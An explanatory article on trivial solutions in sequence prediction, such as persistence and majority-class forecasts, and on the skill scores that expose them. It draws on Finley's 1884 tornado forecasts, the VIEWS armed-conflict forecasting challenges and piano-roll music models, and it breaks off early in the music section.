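# Trivial solutions in sequence prediction: models that copy their input or predict the majority, and how to detect them

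## Why copying and majority guessing score well

Sequence prediction is the task of estimating later members of an ordered series from earlier ones, such as tomorrow's temperature from this week's readings or the next note of a melody from the notes before it. The forecast horizon is the time between the last observation and the moment being predicted. The target may be a number, such as a wind speed, or a label, such as "storm" or "no storm". Forecasters call an event rare or sparse when it occupies only a small share of the time steps, and they call that share the base rate. A transition is a time step at which the state differs from the step before, and an onset is a transition into an event.

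Two trivial predictors involve little or no learning but can score well enough to look competent. The persistence baseline repeats the last observed value. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Persistence* entry lists it as an objective standard for checking weather forecasts. Van den Dool and Nap (1981), in *An explanation of persistence in monthly mean temperatures in the Netherlands*, called it a "lazy man's forecast" and remarked that laborious methods had trouble improving on it. The majority baseline always predicts the most frequent class, which for a rare event means always predicting "no event".

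A trained model can learn to do much the same thing without being programmed to. Its output then changes only after the event has appeared in its input, which makes the model a reactive solution. For example, a storm warning might switch on an hour after each storm begins and off an hour after it ends. On a chart, the warnings would closely match the storms, but nobody would get any notice. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains why such charts mislead. People looking at them judge the horizontal gap between the forecast curve and the observed curve, which is small if the forecast is just the observed curve moved one step to the right. The error is the vertical gap, which can be large wherever the curve is steep.

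Most published results rest on a handful of scores:

- Accuracy is the share of all time steps at which the prediction matches the outcome.
- Precision is the share of predicted event steps at which an event did occur.
- Recall is the share of actual event steps that the model flagged.
- The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R).
- Mean squared error is the average of (forecast − outcome)².
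- Mean absolute error is the average of |forecast − outcome|.

Each of these metrics weights all time steps equally. In a slowly changing or sparse series, nearly all time steps are easy to predict, and the few hard ones, where something changes, barely affect the total score.

### Always predicting "no event"

If an event has base rate p, the majority baseline is wrong only at the steps where the event occurs, so its accuracy is 1 − p. For an event that occurs in 1% of the hours in a year, that is 99%. Recall reveals the failure because the baseline never predicts the event, which makes its recall zero. Its precision is undefined because there are no predicted events to divide by, and its F-measure counts as zero.

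Mean absolute error also favors majority guessing, but less obviously. If a model predicts the same value c for every outcome, raising c by a small amount d adds d to the total error for each outcome below c and subtracts d for each outcome above it. The total stops falling when as many outcomes lie below c as above it, which is at the median. If more than half of the outcomes are zero, the median is zero, so always predicting zero gives a lower error than any other constant.

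Suppose an event counts as 1, its absence as 0, and the base rate is 0.2. Answering 0 at every step gives a mean absolute error of 0.2. Answering 0.2, the true frequency, gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is 60% worse. Squared error reverses the order, with 0.16 for the true frequency and 0.20 for always answering 0. Under absolute error, 0 is also the best answer at any single step where the chance of an event is below one half, so a model that correctly estimates a 40% risk at a high-risk step would score better on average by answering 0.

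A constant guess can score better than an informed forecast under some error measures. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process behind the data and issued the true conditional mean each day, which is the average outcome given everything known at the time. Another always answered 0.05. The constant forecast had a lower absolute error than the informed one (0.96 versus 0.97) but a higher squared error (7.61 versus 5.07). The informed forecaster could reduce the absolute error to 0.86 by issuing the conditional median instead, which in this process is a bit under half of the conditional mean. In general, the mean of the forecaster's distribution minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error.

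A similar result has appeared with real disease counts. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) compares the means of a model's one-step-ahead forecasts with naive methods, including a constant "fence-sitter" forecast, and finds that one of the naive methods has a lower absolute error than the model. The mismatch between forecast and error measure can also bias comparisons between serious methods. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that train their own method on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error, then rank them by absolute error.

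### Repeating the last value

For persistence the relevant property is how slowly the series changes. Take a stationary series, meaning one whose mean, variance and correlations do not shift over time. Call its mean m, its variance s², and its autocorrelation at the forecast horizon r. (Autocorrelation is the correlation between the series and a copy of itself displaced by the horizon; it is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the old value carries no linear information about the new one.)

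Always forecasting the mean gives a mean squared error of s², by the definition of variance. Copying makes an error equal to the difference between the new value and the old one. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so the mean squared error of copying is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

Copying therefore has a lower error than predicting the mean when r exceeds 0.5. At r = 0.95, its error is a tenth of the mean's. As r falls to zero, its error rises to twice that of the mean, because the random deviation of the copied value adds to that of the next value. This pattern is familiar to weather modellers. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) describes persistence as having a lower root-mean-square error than the long-term average at short lead times and levelling off at √2 times the average's error at long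 ones.

Real series fall on both sides of the 0.5 threshold. At De Bilt, an inland Dutch station with records from 1849 to 1975, van den Dool and Nap found that the correlation between the average air temperatures of adjacent months peaks at about 0.4, at the end of winter and again at the end of summer, and is negligible in parts of spring and autumn. Because the correlation stays below 0.5, forecasting the normal temperature does better all year round than carrying last month's departure from normal into the next month. The surface temperature of the North Sea changes more slowly. Its month-to-month correlation stays above 0.6 except from June to July and between October and January, so copying does better there for most of the year.

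The 0.5 rule applies to squared error, and the threshold changes with a different score. The same study sorted months into three equally common classes (below normal, normal, above normal) and counted correct forecasts. At De Bilt, repeating last month's class still scored 6 percentage points above chance, averaged over the year. With equally common classes there is no majority to guess, and even a weak positive correlation makes copying more accurate than chance.

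Long gaps between observations can make copying a poor choice even where it is the default. *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* (2026), a system for forecasting bleaching in farmed seaweed, had been filling gaps in its dissolved-nitrogen input with the last measurement, in one case carrying a May value 132 days into October. In a check on 22,736 pairs of consecutive measurements from 425 stations, using each station's seasonal average instead reduced absolute error by 26% to 36% at every gap length. For a normally distributed series with no seasons and no correlation left between the two readings, the formulas above imply a reduction of 29%. Some of the observed reduction must come from avoiding the error of carrying a value from one season into another, but the old readings cannot have had much predictive value.

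### When the best forecast looks like a copy

Copying and forecasting the mean are the two ends of one family of forecasts,

m + k(x − m),

where x is the last observed value and k is the weight on its departure from the mean. Setting k = 1 copies x, and k = 0 returns the mean. The mean squared error of this forecast is s²(1 − 2kr + k²), which is lowest at k = r. The best member of the family is a copy of the last value, shrunk towards the mean by the factor r, and its error is s²(1 − r²).

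Meteorologists call this forecast damped persistence or, in solar forecasting, CLIPER, short for "climatology" and "persistence". *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) derives it from the correlation structure of the series. *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes* (Voyant, Banes and colleagues, 2026) derives it by minimising squared error directly. The 2022 paper gives an example with r = 0.7, where the forecast is 0.7 times the last value plus 0.3 times the mean, and the expected squared error is about half the variance.

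| Autocorrelation r | Copying | Always the mean | Shrunken copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.0975 |

(Mean squared error, in units of the variance s².)

So far the shrunken copy is only the best forecast of one simple form. For one important kind of series it is the best forecast of any form. In a first-order autoregressive series each value equals the mean, plus a fixed fraction a of the previous departure from the mean, plus fresh noise that is independent of everything earlier:

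next value = m + a(x − m) + noise.

The noise averages zero, so the conditional mean of the next value is m + a(x − m). At a horizon of h steps, the fraction a becomes a^h, which is also the autocorrelation at that horizon. Since the conditional mean minimises squared error, no function of the past can do better, including a neural network of any size. A network trained on squared error with enough data should converge on this forecast. On a plot, the forecast will look like a slightly flattened copy of the observations, delayed by the length of the horizon, and at long horizons it will be nearly a straight line at the mean, so an observer could easily conclude that the model has learned nothing.

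When r is high, training tends to settle near a copy because copying has almost the lowest error achievable from the series alone. Its error exceeds the optimum by s²(1 − r)², which is 0.25% of the variance at r = 0.95. Any larger improvement has to come from some other input.

When a = 1, the autoregressive series becomes a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus noise. It is no longer stationary and has no fixed mean to shrink towards, so copying the last value gives the best forecast. Any lead over copying on such a series is luck, which a large enough test set should reveal. Hewamalage and colleagues trained several machine-learning models on a simulated random walk and got forecasts very similar to the naive one. They count stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the series that are close to random walks, where even good methods often improve on copying by only a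 few percent.

In some other series, copying the last value ignores structure that could improve the forecast. *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* treats the Atlantic's overturning circulation as a damped oscillation driven by noise. Under this model, the best forecast uses the current rate of change as well as the current value. Its squared error takes 7.2 years to reach half of the long-run variance, compared with 4.4 years for copying. Sunlight also has useful structure, because its daily cycle is known in advance. The 2026 study by Voyant, Banes and colleagues tested forecasts of solar irradiance at 68 ground stations, from 30 minutes to six hours ahead. Methods that used the previous day's value for the same time of day outperformed their counterparts without it, and the gap widened with the horizon.

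A forecast curve that lags the data is therefore weak evidence of failure by itself, because the series and the other available inputs may have contained no information about the coming change. A copy shrunk toward the average is a harder baseline to beat than either the plain copy or the average, and some builders of AI weather models now use it. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) compares its long-range forecasts with a version that takes the past week's average departure from the seasonal normal and shrinks it toward zero.

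### A thousand time steps

For example, a yes/no record of 1,000 steps might contain 10 well-separated events of 20 steps each, for a base rate of 20%. When forecasting one step ahead, the majority baseline is wrong at all 200 event steps and scores 80%. Copying is wrong only when each event begins and just after it ends, so it makes 20 errors and scores 98%.

If every event lasts only one step instead, copying still makes 20 errors, because it misses each event and then predicts it one step late. The majority baseline makes only 10 errors and scores 99%.

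| Record | Rule | Errors | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 events of 20 steps | Copying | 20 | 98% | 95% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 10 events of 20 steps | Majority | 200 | 80% | none | 0% | 0 |
| 10 events of 1 step | Copying | 20 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 events of 1 step | Majority | 10 | 99% | none | 0% | 0 |

Precision and recall quickly expose the majority baseline, but they don't expose copying when events last many steps. In the record with long events, copying correctly predicts 19 of every 20 event steps and gets an F-measure of 0.95, yet it predicts none of the ten onsets and would score zero on transitions alone.

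Accuracy can even rank a useful forecaster below the copy. Suppose a model predicts all ten onsets correctly and otherwise copies. It still errs at the ten endings, so its accuracy is 99%, compared with 98% for the copy. If it also raises 15 one-step false alarms over the 800 quiet steps, it makes 25 errors and its accuracy falls to 97.5%. Most people who need a warning would still prefer this model to the copy.

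When predicting one step ahead, copying makes two errors per event, while the majority baseline makes one error for every step of the event. Copying therefore scores higher on well-separated events if they last more than two steps on average. At longer horizons, events must last longer for copying to beat the baseline. Copying h steps ahead shifts the whole record by h steps, which causes 2h errors per event as long as the event lasts at least h steps. With 20-step events and a majority baseline of 80%, copying scores 90% at five steps ahead and 80% at ten.

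The two-step rule agrees with a result for random events. In *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, Briggs and Ruppert study events that form a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of an event depends only on whether one occurred at the step before. When false alarms and misses are equally bad, the best naive forecast is "yes" if that chance exceeds one half and "no" otherwise. If the chance is below one half both after an event and after a quiet step, the best naive forecast is always "no". An event that continues with a chance of exactly one half lasts two steps on average, so this threshold matches the two-step rule.

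Over 321 daily rain forecasts for Oklahoma City, it rained on 21% of days. It rained on 27% of the days after a wet day and 19% of the days after a dry one, and wet spells lasted less than a day and a half on average. Always predicting "dry" is therefore right 79% of the time, and predicting "same as yesterday" is right about 70% of the time, calculated from these frequencies.

### Measuring improvement over a baseline

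If a bare 98% can mean anything from excellent to useless, the natural remedy is to report it relative to a trivial predictor. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research separates accuracy, the agreement between forecast and observation, from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast such as chance, persistence or the long-term average. Fowler, Bullock and Brown, in *Transformed Skill Scores*, give the general formula:

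skill score = (A − A_ref) / (A_perf − A_ref).

A is the score of the forecast under test, A_ref that of the reference and A_perf that of a perfect forecast. For an error measure, a perfect forecast scores zero, and the formula reduces to 1 − (error / reference error). EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, gives the range as minus infinity to 1. If the reference errs by 2 degrees on average, a skill score of 0.25 means an average error half a degree smaller. If the score is below zero, the user might as well switch to the reference. The 14-day rain forecasts for New York that Briggs and Ruppert collected from AccuWeather in the winter of 2000–01 scored below zero. Any user would have done better with the best naive forecast, however they weighed misses against false alarms. The debate over such scores began more than a century ago with Finley's tornado forecasts.

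A high skill score can mislead when the reference is weak. In the record with 20-step events, a model with 98.5% accuracy has a skill score of 0.925 against the majority baseline but only 0.25 against copying. Copying itself scores 0.90 against the majority baseline, so a report that used only that reference would make a model that copies its input look highly skilled. In Oklahoma City, copying is the weaker reference. The better of the two forecasters there had a skill score of 0.25 against "always dry" and roughly 0.48 against "same as yesterday".

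Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, starts from the agreed principle that the most accurate naive method should serve as the reference. He points out that meteorologists had known for more than thirty years when persistence beats the long-term average, and that an optimal mixture of the two beats both. This knowledge had little effect on how people evaluated forecasts, perhaps partly because using the mixture as the reference lowers everyone's skill scores.

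Even with the right reference forecast, the highest achievable skill score is often far below 1. For a first-order autoregressive series with lag-one autocorrelation r, the best possible forecast has a squared-error skill score of r² against the mean and (1 − r)/2 against persistence. At r = 0.95, these are 0.90 and 0.025, so a model whose squared error is 2.5% lower than that of copying cannot be improved using past values.

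## Predicting that nothing will happen: tornadoes in 1884 and armed conflict today

From March to May 1884, John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he studied the latest weather maps and forecast whether conditions would be favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours, in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. A "favorable" forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud appeared in the district in that time. In the results he published in July, more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) dates the first substantial work on how to check forecasts to the dispute that followed.

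| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's accuracy is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6%. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, a base rate of 1.8%, so a forecaster who never predicted one would have scored 2,752 / 2,803 = 98.2%. The geologist G. K. Gilbert published this objection two months after Finley's article. A letter to *Science* in August, signed only "G.", had already made the same point: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. This is now called the accuracy paradox, and Ebert and Milne (2022) remark in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that people still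 often overlook it.

Changing a "no tornado" forecast into a warning gains one correct forecast if a tornado comes and loses one if it doesn't. Warnings therefore raise accuracy above that of the constant forecast only if more than half of them come true. Of Finley's 100 warnings, 28 came true, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than the constant forecast would have. His monthly figures, which Murphy reprints, include examples of both outcomes. In March, 6 of 43 warnings came true, and his accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 98.3% for the constant forecast. In the periods starting at 3 p.m. in May, 8 of 10 came true, and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for the constant forecast.

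Finley could even have raised his accuracy by discarding about half of his warnings at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines him tossing a coin after each warning and keeping the warning only if the coin lands heads. With 51 warnings left, he would have had about 14 hits and 37 false alarms, and his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%.

### Scores that correct for chance

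Gilbert identified a "serious fallacy" in Finley's percentage: it treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, although "no tornado" is nearly always right. His remedy was to subtract the successes that luck alone would bring. Write a for hits, b for false alarms, c for misses, d for correct negatives and n for the total. If a forecaster issues a + b warnings at random, a share (a + c)/n of them should come true, so

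expected lucky hits L = (a + b)(a + c) / n.

For Finley this is 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.8. He had 28 hits, about 15 times as many. Three scores still in use build on this comparison:

- The Gilbert score is (a − L) / (a + b + c − L). It takes the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed and gives the share that were hits, after removing the lucky hits from both counts. For Finley it is 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.22.
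- The Peirce score is a/(a + c) − b/(b + d), the share of tornadoes that the forecaster warned of minus the share of quiet occasions with a false alarm. For Finley it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.
- The Heidke score is the general skill score from the previous section, applied to accuracy, with a random forecaster as the reference. Someone issuing 100 warnings at random would be right 94.7% of the time, so Finley's score is (0.966 − 0.947) / (1 − 0.947), or 0.36 before rounding the inputs.

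The logician C. S. Peirce derived his formula differently, by imagining a forecaster who is infallible on a share i of occasions and issues random warnings at a rate q on the rest. Such a forecaster catches a share i + (1 − i)q of the tornadoes and raises false alarms on a share (1 − i)q of the quiet occasions. Subtracting the second share from the first gives i. On this reading, Finley did as well as someone who knew the answer 52% of the time and issued random warnings on 5.5% of the remaining occasions.

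All three scores have ad − bc in the numerator once the fractions are cleared. A forecaster who never warns has a = b = 0, and one who always warns has c = d = 0, so ad − bc is zero in both cases.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Gilbert | Peirce | Heidke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Finley, keeping about half his warnings at random | 97.4% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Never a tornado | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
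| Always a tornado | 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from the first row to the third, while each of the other scores falls. The Heidke score H follows from the Gilbert score G by the formula H = 2G/(1 + G), so the two scores always rank forecasters in the same order, and reporting both adds no information.

So Finley's forecasts did have some skill that their accuracy did not show. Stephenson tests this with the odds ratio, ad/bc, which equals 1 when forecasts and outcomes are unrelated. Finley's is 45, and its logarithm is about 12 standard errors from zero, the value expected by chance. The calculation treats the 2,803 occasions as independent, which overstates the certainty somewhat if outbreaks hit several districts on the same day, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

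The result depends on the reference forecast, though. Chance-corrected scores compare a forecaster with one who issues the same number of warnings at random, which is much less accurate than never forecasting a tornado. With "never a tornado" as the reference, Finley's skill score for accuracy is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86. Both figures are correct. His warnings carried information about where tornadoes would form. But anyone who minded a false alarm as much as a miss would have done better to ignore them, though few people in a tornado district would weigh the two errors equally.

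### Choosing a score when events are rare

Ebert and Milne, philosophers at the University of Stirling, argue that the Peirce score is the only one in the forecasting literature suited to rare and severe events. They require a measure of skill to correct for chance, and the F-measure has no built-in correction. They also require it to have the right "direction of fit", an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a shopper's goods differ from the shopping list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if a detective following the shopper writes down the wrong goods, the mistake is in the notes. Forecasts are like the detective's notes because they have to fit the weather.

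A measure of forecasting skill should therefore hold the weather fixed. The Peirce score does this because its two fractions are shares of the tornadoes and of the quiet occasions. The Clayton score, a/(a + b) − c/(c + d), holds the forecasts fixed instead. Ebert and Milne object for that reason to the Clayton score and to every other score that includes precision. They call the Heidke score incoherent because its best possible result is a flawless record, but it corrects that result for chance using the number of warnings actually issued.

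Their remaining requirement is that a miss should count for more than a false alarm. The Peirce score can also be written as

1 − c/(a + c) − b/(b + d).

In Finley's table, each miss lowers the Peirce score by 1/51 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a miss counts 54 times as much. The Heidke and Gilbert scores don't change if the numbers of misses and false alarms are swapped. Ebert and Milne compare two forecasters with five hits and 500 correct negatives each. The first has five false alarms and one miss, and the second has one false alarm and five misses. Both are 98.8% accurate and have a Heidke score of 0.619, but the Peirce score is 0.823 for the first and 0.498 for the second.

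The example is weaker than it looks because one record has six events and the other has ten, so the two forecasters can't have faced the same weather. By the direction-of-fit argument, a comparison should hold the weather fixed. The algebra is enough to establish the point about weighting without this example.

The oldest objection to the Peirce score dates from 1885, when the mathematician M. H. Doolittle complained that it gives very little weight to the proportion of predictions that come true. His own measure, the product of the Peirce and Clayton scores, gives Finley 0.14. This problem grows as events become rarer. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research center, notes that the Peirce score then approaches the hit rate, because correct negatives far outnumber false alarms.

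For example, suppose Finley had issued 500 more warnings and caught ten more tornadoes with them. He would have had 38 hits and 562 false alarms, and only 6% of his warnings would have come true. His Peirce score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.54, while his Heidke score would have dropped from 0.36 to 0.09. On average, an extra warning raises the Peirce score whenever the chance of a tornado is above the base rate, here 1.8%, but it raises accuracy only when the chance is above 50%.

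A threshold of 1.8% may be right for tornadoes, but the score would set the same threshold for any harmless event with the same base rate, because the weight on a miss comes entirely from rarity. Ebert and Milne concede part of this when they say that the feature would become a liability for events that are severe but common. The weight also depends on how the districts are drawn. If Finley had divided his quiet districts into smaller ones, he would have recorded more correct negatives, and each false alarm would have lowered his score less, even though he knew no more about tornadoes.

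People deciding whether to act on a warning also need to know the forecaster's precision, the share of warnings that come true. The Peirce score works well as a test for forecasters who always give the same answer, but a model optimized for it alone tends to raise far too many alarms unless a miss is as much worse than a false alarm as the base rate implies. None of these scores is a reliable test for copying, which a later section covers.

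### War deaths and the no-change forecast

Forecasters of armed conflict face Finley's problem on a larger scale. VIEWS, an early-warning project run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts monthly deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. It covers whole countries and grid cells half a degree wide, about 55 kilometers near the equator. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which supplies the death counts, records no deaths in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months.

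The project has held two forecasting competitions. The first drew 15 teams, as Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022) report in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*. The teams forecast changes in violence in Africa two to seven months ahead, on a logarithmic scale:

change = log(deaths in target month + 1) − log(deaths in last known month + 1).

With this target, predicting zero means copying the last known count, so the no-change benchmark is the persistence baseline. Where there were no deaths in the last known month, it also predicts continued peace. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reports results for October 2020 to March 2021, which was still in the future when the forecasts were made, and for a test period that had already passed.

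The organizers had announced mean squared error as a criterion. They then added their own score, TADDA ("targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation"), because forecasting escalation before a de-escalation seemed worse than an ordinary error of the same size. TADDA is the absolute error plus a penalty for getting the direction wrong. The penalty applies when the forecast and outcome lie on opposite sides of a tolerance band around zero, set at a change of about 5%. It equals the distance from the forecast to the near edge of the band.

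No entry beat the no-change forecast on TADDA in either period. The independent scoring committee decided to rely mainly on squared error, because ranking by TADDA would have favored whichever model stayed closest to predicting no change.

*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happened. Absolute error already draws forecasts to the median, as the previous section showed, and the direction penalty pulls them even closer to zero. A forecaster who is only slightly more than 50% sure of an escalation does best to forecast the edge of the tolerance band, however large the escalation might be. Forecasting beyond the edge improves the expected score only when the forecaster's confidence exceeds a threshold between one half and two thirds, which depends on the chance of a de-escalation.

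In their worked example, the forecaster knows the exact distribution of outcomes, which has a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. A forecast of 0.060 has the best expected TADDA score (lower is better). Forecasting the mean gives an expected score of 0.219, while forecasting zero gives 0.216. Most entrants had built their models to minimize squared error, which in effect meant forecasting the mean, so they could have lost to the no-change forecast on TADDA even with perfect knowledge of the risks.

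Bracher and colleagues then built a very simple competing model from the death counts of the last nine months. It forecasts a return to the average of those months on the log scale when the goal is to minimize squared error. For TADDA, it uses the same nine values to pick the forecast that is best under that score. The table gives average scores for countries in 2017–2019. The VIEWS ensemble is a weighted combination of models.

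| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Nine months, tuned to squared error | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Nine months, tuned to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The no-change forecast is the worst of the four on squared error and second best on TADDA. The ensemble's squared error is 30% lower than that of no change, but a nine-month average does almost as well, with an error 28% lower. The average uses no machine learning and no data besides past deaths. At two, three and four months ahead, it has a lower error than the ensemble.

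### The 2023/24 challenge

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the newer competition, which attracted 24 entries from 13 teams. Teams had to submit a probability distribution over the number of deaths for each place and month, as up to 1,000 sample values. Teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data up to the previous October, and then the true future from July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024. Country forecasts covered the world, and grid forecasts covered Africa and the Middle East.

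The organizers gave up single-number forecasts because these cluster around zero in the places where a warning would be most useful. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both have a mean of 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently. The organizers also stopped taking logarithms of the counts, because this meant first adding 1 to every count, an arbitrary step that has a large effect when most counts are zero. They also expected models that forecast above zero to benefit more from raw counts.

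Their main score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For each possible number of deaths x, it takes the forecast probability of at most x deaths, subtracts 1 if the actual number was at most x and 0 otherwise, squares the difference, and sums the squares over all x. Lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the average CRPS of an all-zero forecast is the average number of deaths.

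Forecasters minimize their expected CRPS by reporting the probabilities they believe, so they have no incentive to shade their forecasts toward zero. But the all-zero forecast still scores nearly as well as an ideal one when deaths are rare. Suppose a cell has a chance p of seeing k deaths and otherwise sees none. The all-zero forecast has an expected CRPS of pk. A forecaster who reports the risk exactly has an expected CRPS of p(1 − p)k, which is lower by a fraction p. If the true risk is 3%, reporting it exactly lowers the expected CRPS by 3%.

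The organizers also used two secondary scores. The first, a logarithmic score, is based on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Its usual form becomes infinite if that probability is zero, so the organizers grouped the death counts into 11 bins and added one artificial sample to each bin. An all-zero forecast then scores 0.014 for a cell without deaths and almost 10 for a cell with them. The second, an interval score, is the width of the forecast's 90% range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. In any cell where fewer than 5% of the samples are above zero, that range runs from zero to zero, so forecasts of a 4% risk and of no risk get the same score.

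The organizers supplied an all-zero benchmark and one that repeats the last observed count with some random spread. On the scoring committee's advice, they later added benchmarks they call "conflictology", which use the counts from the past 12 months as the forecast distribution. One team, Drauz and Becker, had submitted the same idea from the start.

| Benchmark (average CRPS, 2018–2023) | Countries | Grid cells |
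|---|---|---|
| All zero | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Last observed count | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Past 12 months | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| Past 12 months, including neighboring cells | n/a | 0.45 |
| Random draws from the past 20 years | 56.17 | 0.45 |

Copying scores very badly here, mostly because of one year. At country level, it beat the all-zero forecast in every year from 2018 to 2021 and was somewhat worse in 2022. In 2023 it scored 679, against 54 for all zeros, because it repeated the counts of October 2022, most likely a peak of the war in Ethiopia, for every month of the year. Since the forecasts are made 3 to 14 months ahead, copying one extreme month produces twelve large errors. The past-12-months benchmark, which spreads its forecast over a range of values, has a CRPS 13% below that of the all-zero forecast for countries. On the grid, no benchmark has a clearly better CRPS than all zeros.

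### How a leading entry compared

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the stronger grid entries. The model first uses an ensemble of decision trees to estimate the chance of any deaths in a cell, then estimates the number of deaths if there are any. Its forecast mixes zeros and positive samples in proportion to the estimated chance.

The version trained on the whole region had a lower CRPS than every benchmark in all six test years. It beat the all-zero forecast by 10% to 12% from 2018 to 2020, by under 2% in 2021 and 2022, and by 4% in 2023. The margins were smallest in the deadliest years, when a few enormous counts that nobody foresaw made up most of the total. The model beat the all-zero forecast by 26% to 31% every year on the logarithmic score, which a very large count can't dominate.

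The team also reduced each distribution to its single most likely value and computed the absolute error. By this measure, the same model did worse than the all-zero forecast in three of the six years. This strongly supports the organizers' decision to ask for distributions, because most of the information that made the model better was in probabilities too small to change its most likely value.

Because the margins were this small, Mittermaier and colleagues checked whether they were meaningful by simulating forecasts that were perfect except that a chosen share of the violent cells had swapped places with peaceful ones. Each additional 10% of misplaced cells raised the CRPS by 0.018 at the 2018 level of violence and by 0.027 at the 2023 level. The model's average lead over the best benchmark was 0.007, equivalent to misplacing about 3% or 4% of the violent cells. The simulation shows how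 large the improvement is but gives little evidence about whether luck could have produced it. The model's wins in all six years are better evidence on that.

In the country-level results, the model ranked fifth of six on the CRPS averaged over all countries, and the all-zero forecast ranked first. About half of the countries had no deaths in a given year. For those countries, the all-zero forecast is perfect, and a model that always allows a small risk comes last. Among countries that did have deaths, the model ranked first on all three scores.

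That second ranking needs careful interpretation because it selects cases by their outcome. A model that exaggerated the risk everywhere would also do well on a test that left out the places where nothing happened. The overall CRPS includes those places, and the model still scored best on it, so exaggeration can't be the whole explanation.

Comparisons on the logarithmic score have a different problem, which is that the score depends on the number of samples in the forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues give the past-12-months benchmark a score of about 0.86 on the grid, while Hegre and colleagues give it 0.08 to 0.10. The first figure appears to come from scoring the benchmark's 12 values without scaling them up. One artificial sample is added to each of the 11 bins, so even if all 12 values correctly predict zero, zero gets a probability of only 13/23, a penalty of 0.82. When the 12 values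 are scaled up to 1,000 samples, the benchmark scores much closer to the model but still worse.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that as of February 2025, early in the true-future round, the simple benchmark conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid cells, with the tree models among the next contenders on the grid. Mittermaier and colleagues report that over the full evaluation, their models ranked first among all contributions at grid level.

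Even this entry predicted where people would die better than when. Its forecasts for a given cell changed from month to month, but the changes rarely matched the observed ones. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the samples were zero before a significant number of deaths occurred. According to the paper, past violence is often the only detailed and fast-changing input available, and it tends to dominate the predictions. Hegre and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the first competition, where even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

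## Music models that repeat the notes already sounding

A piano roll is a grid that records which notes are sounding at each moment. It has 88 rows, one per piano key, and one column per time step. A cell is 1 if its pitch is sounding at that step and 0 otherwise. The task is to predict the next column from all the columns so far. Researchers want such predictors partly for automatic transcription, which turns a recording into written notes. Speech recognition systems combine a model of sounds with a language model that estimates which words are likely, and a music language model could similarly estimate which notes are likely.

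A model that always predicts silence scores zero on the usual metric, the F-measure over cells. Copying the last column scores much higher because most notes last for many steps.

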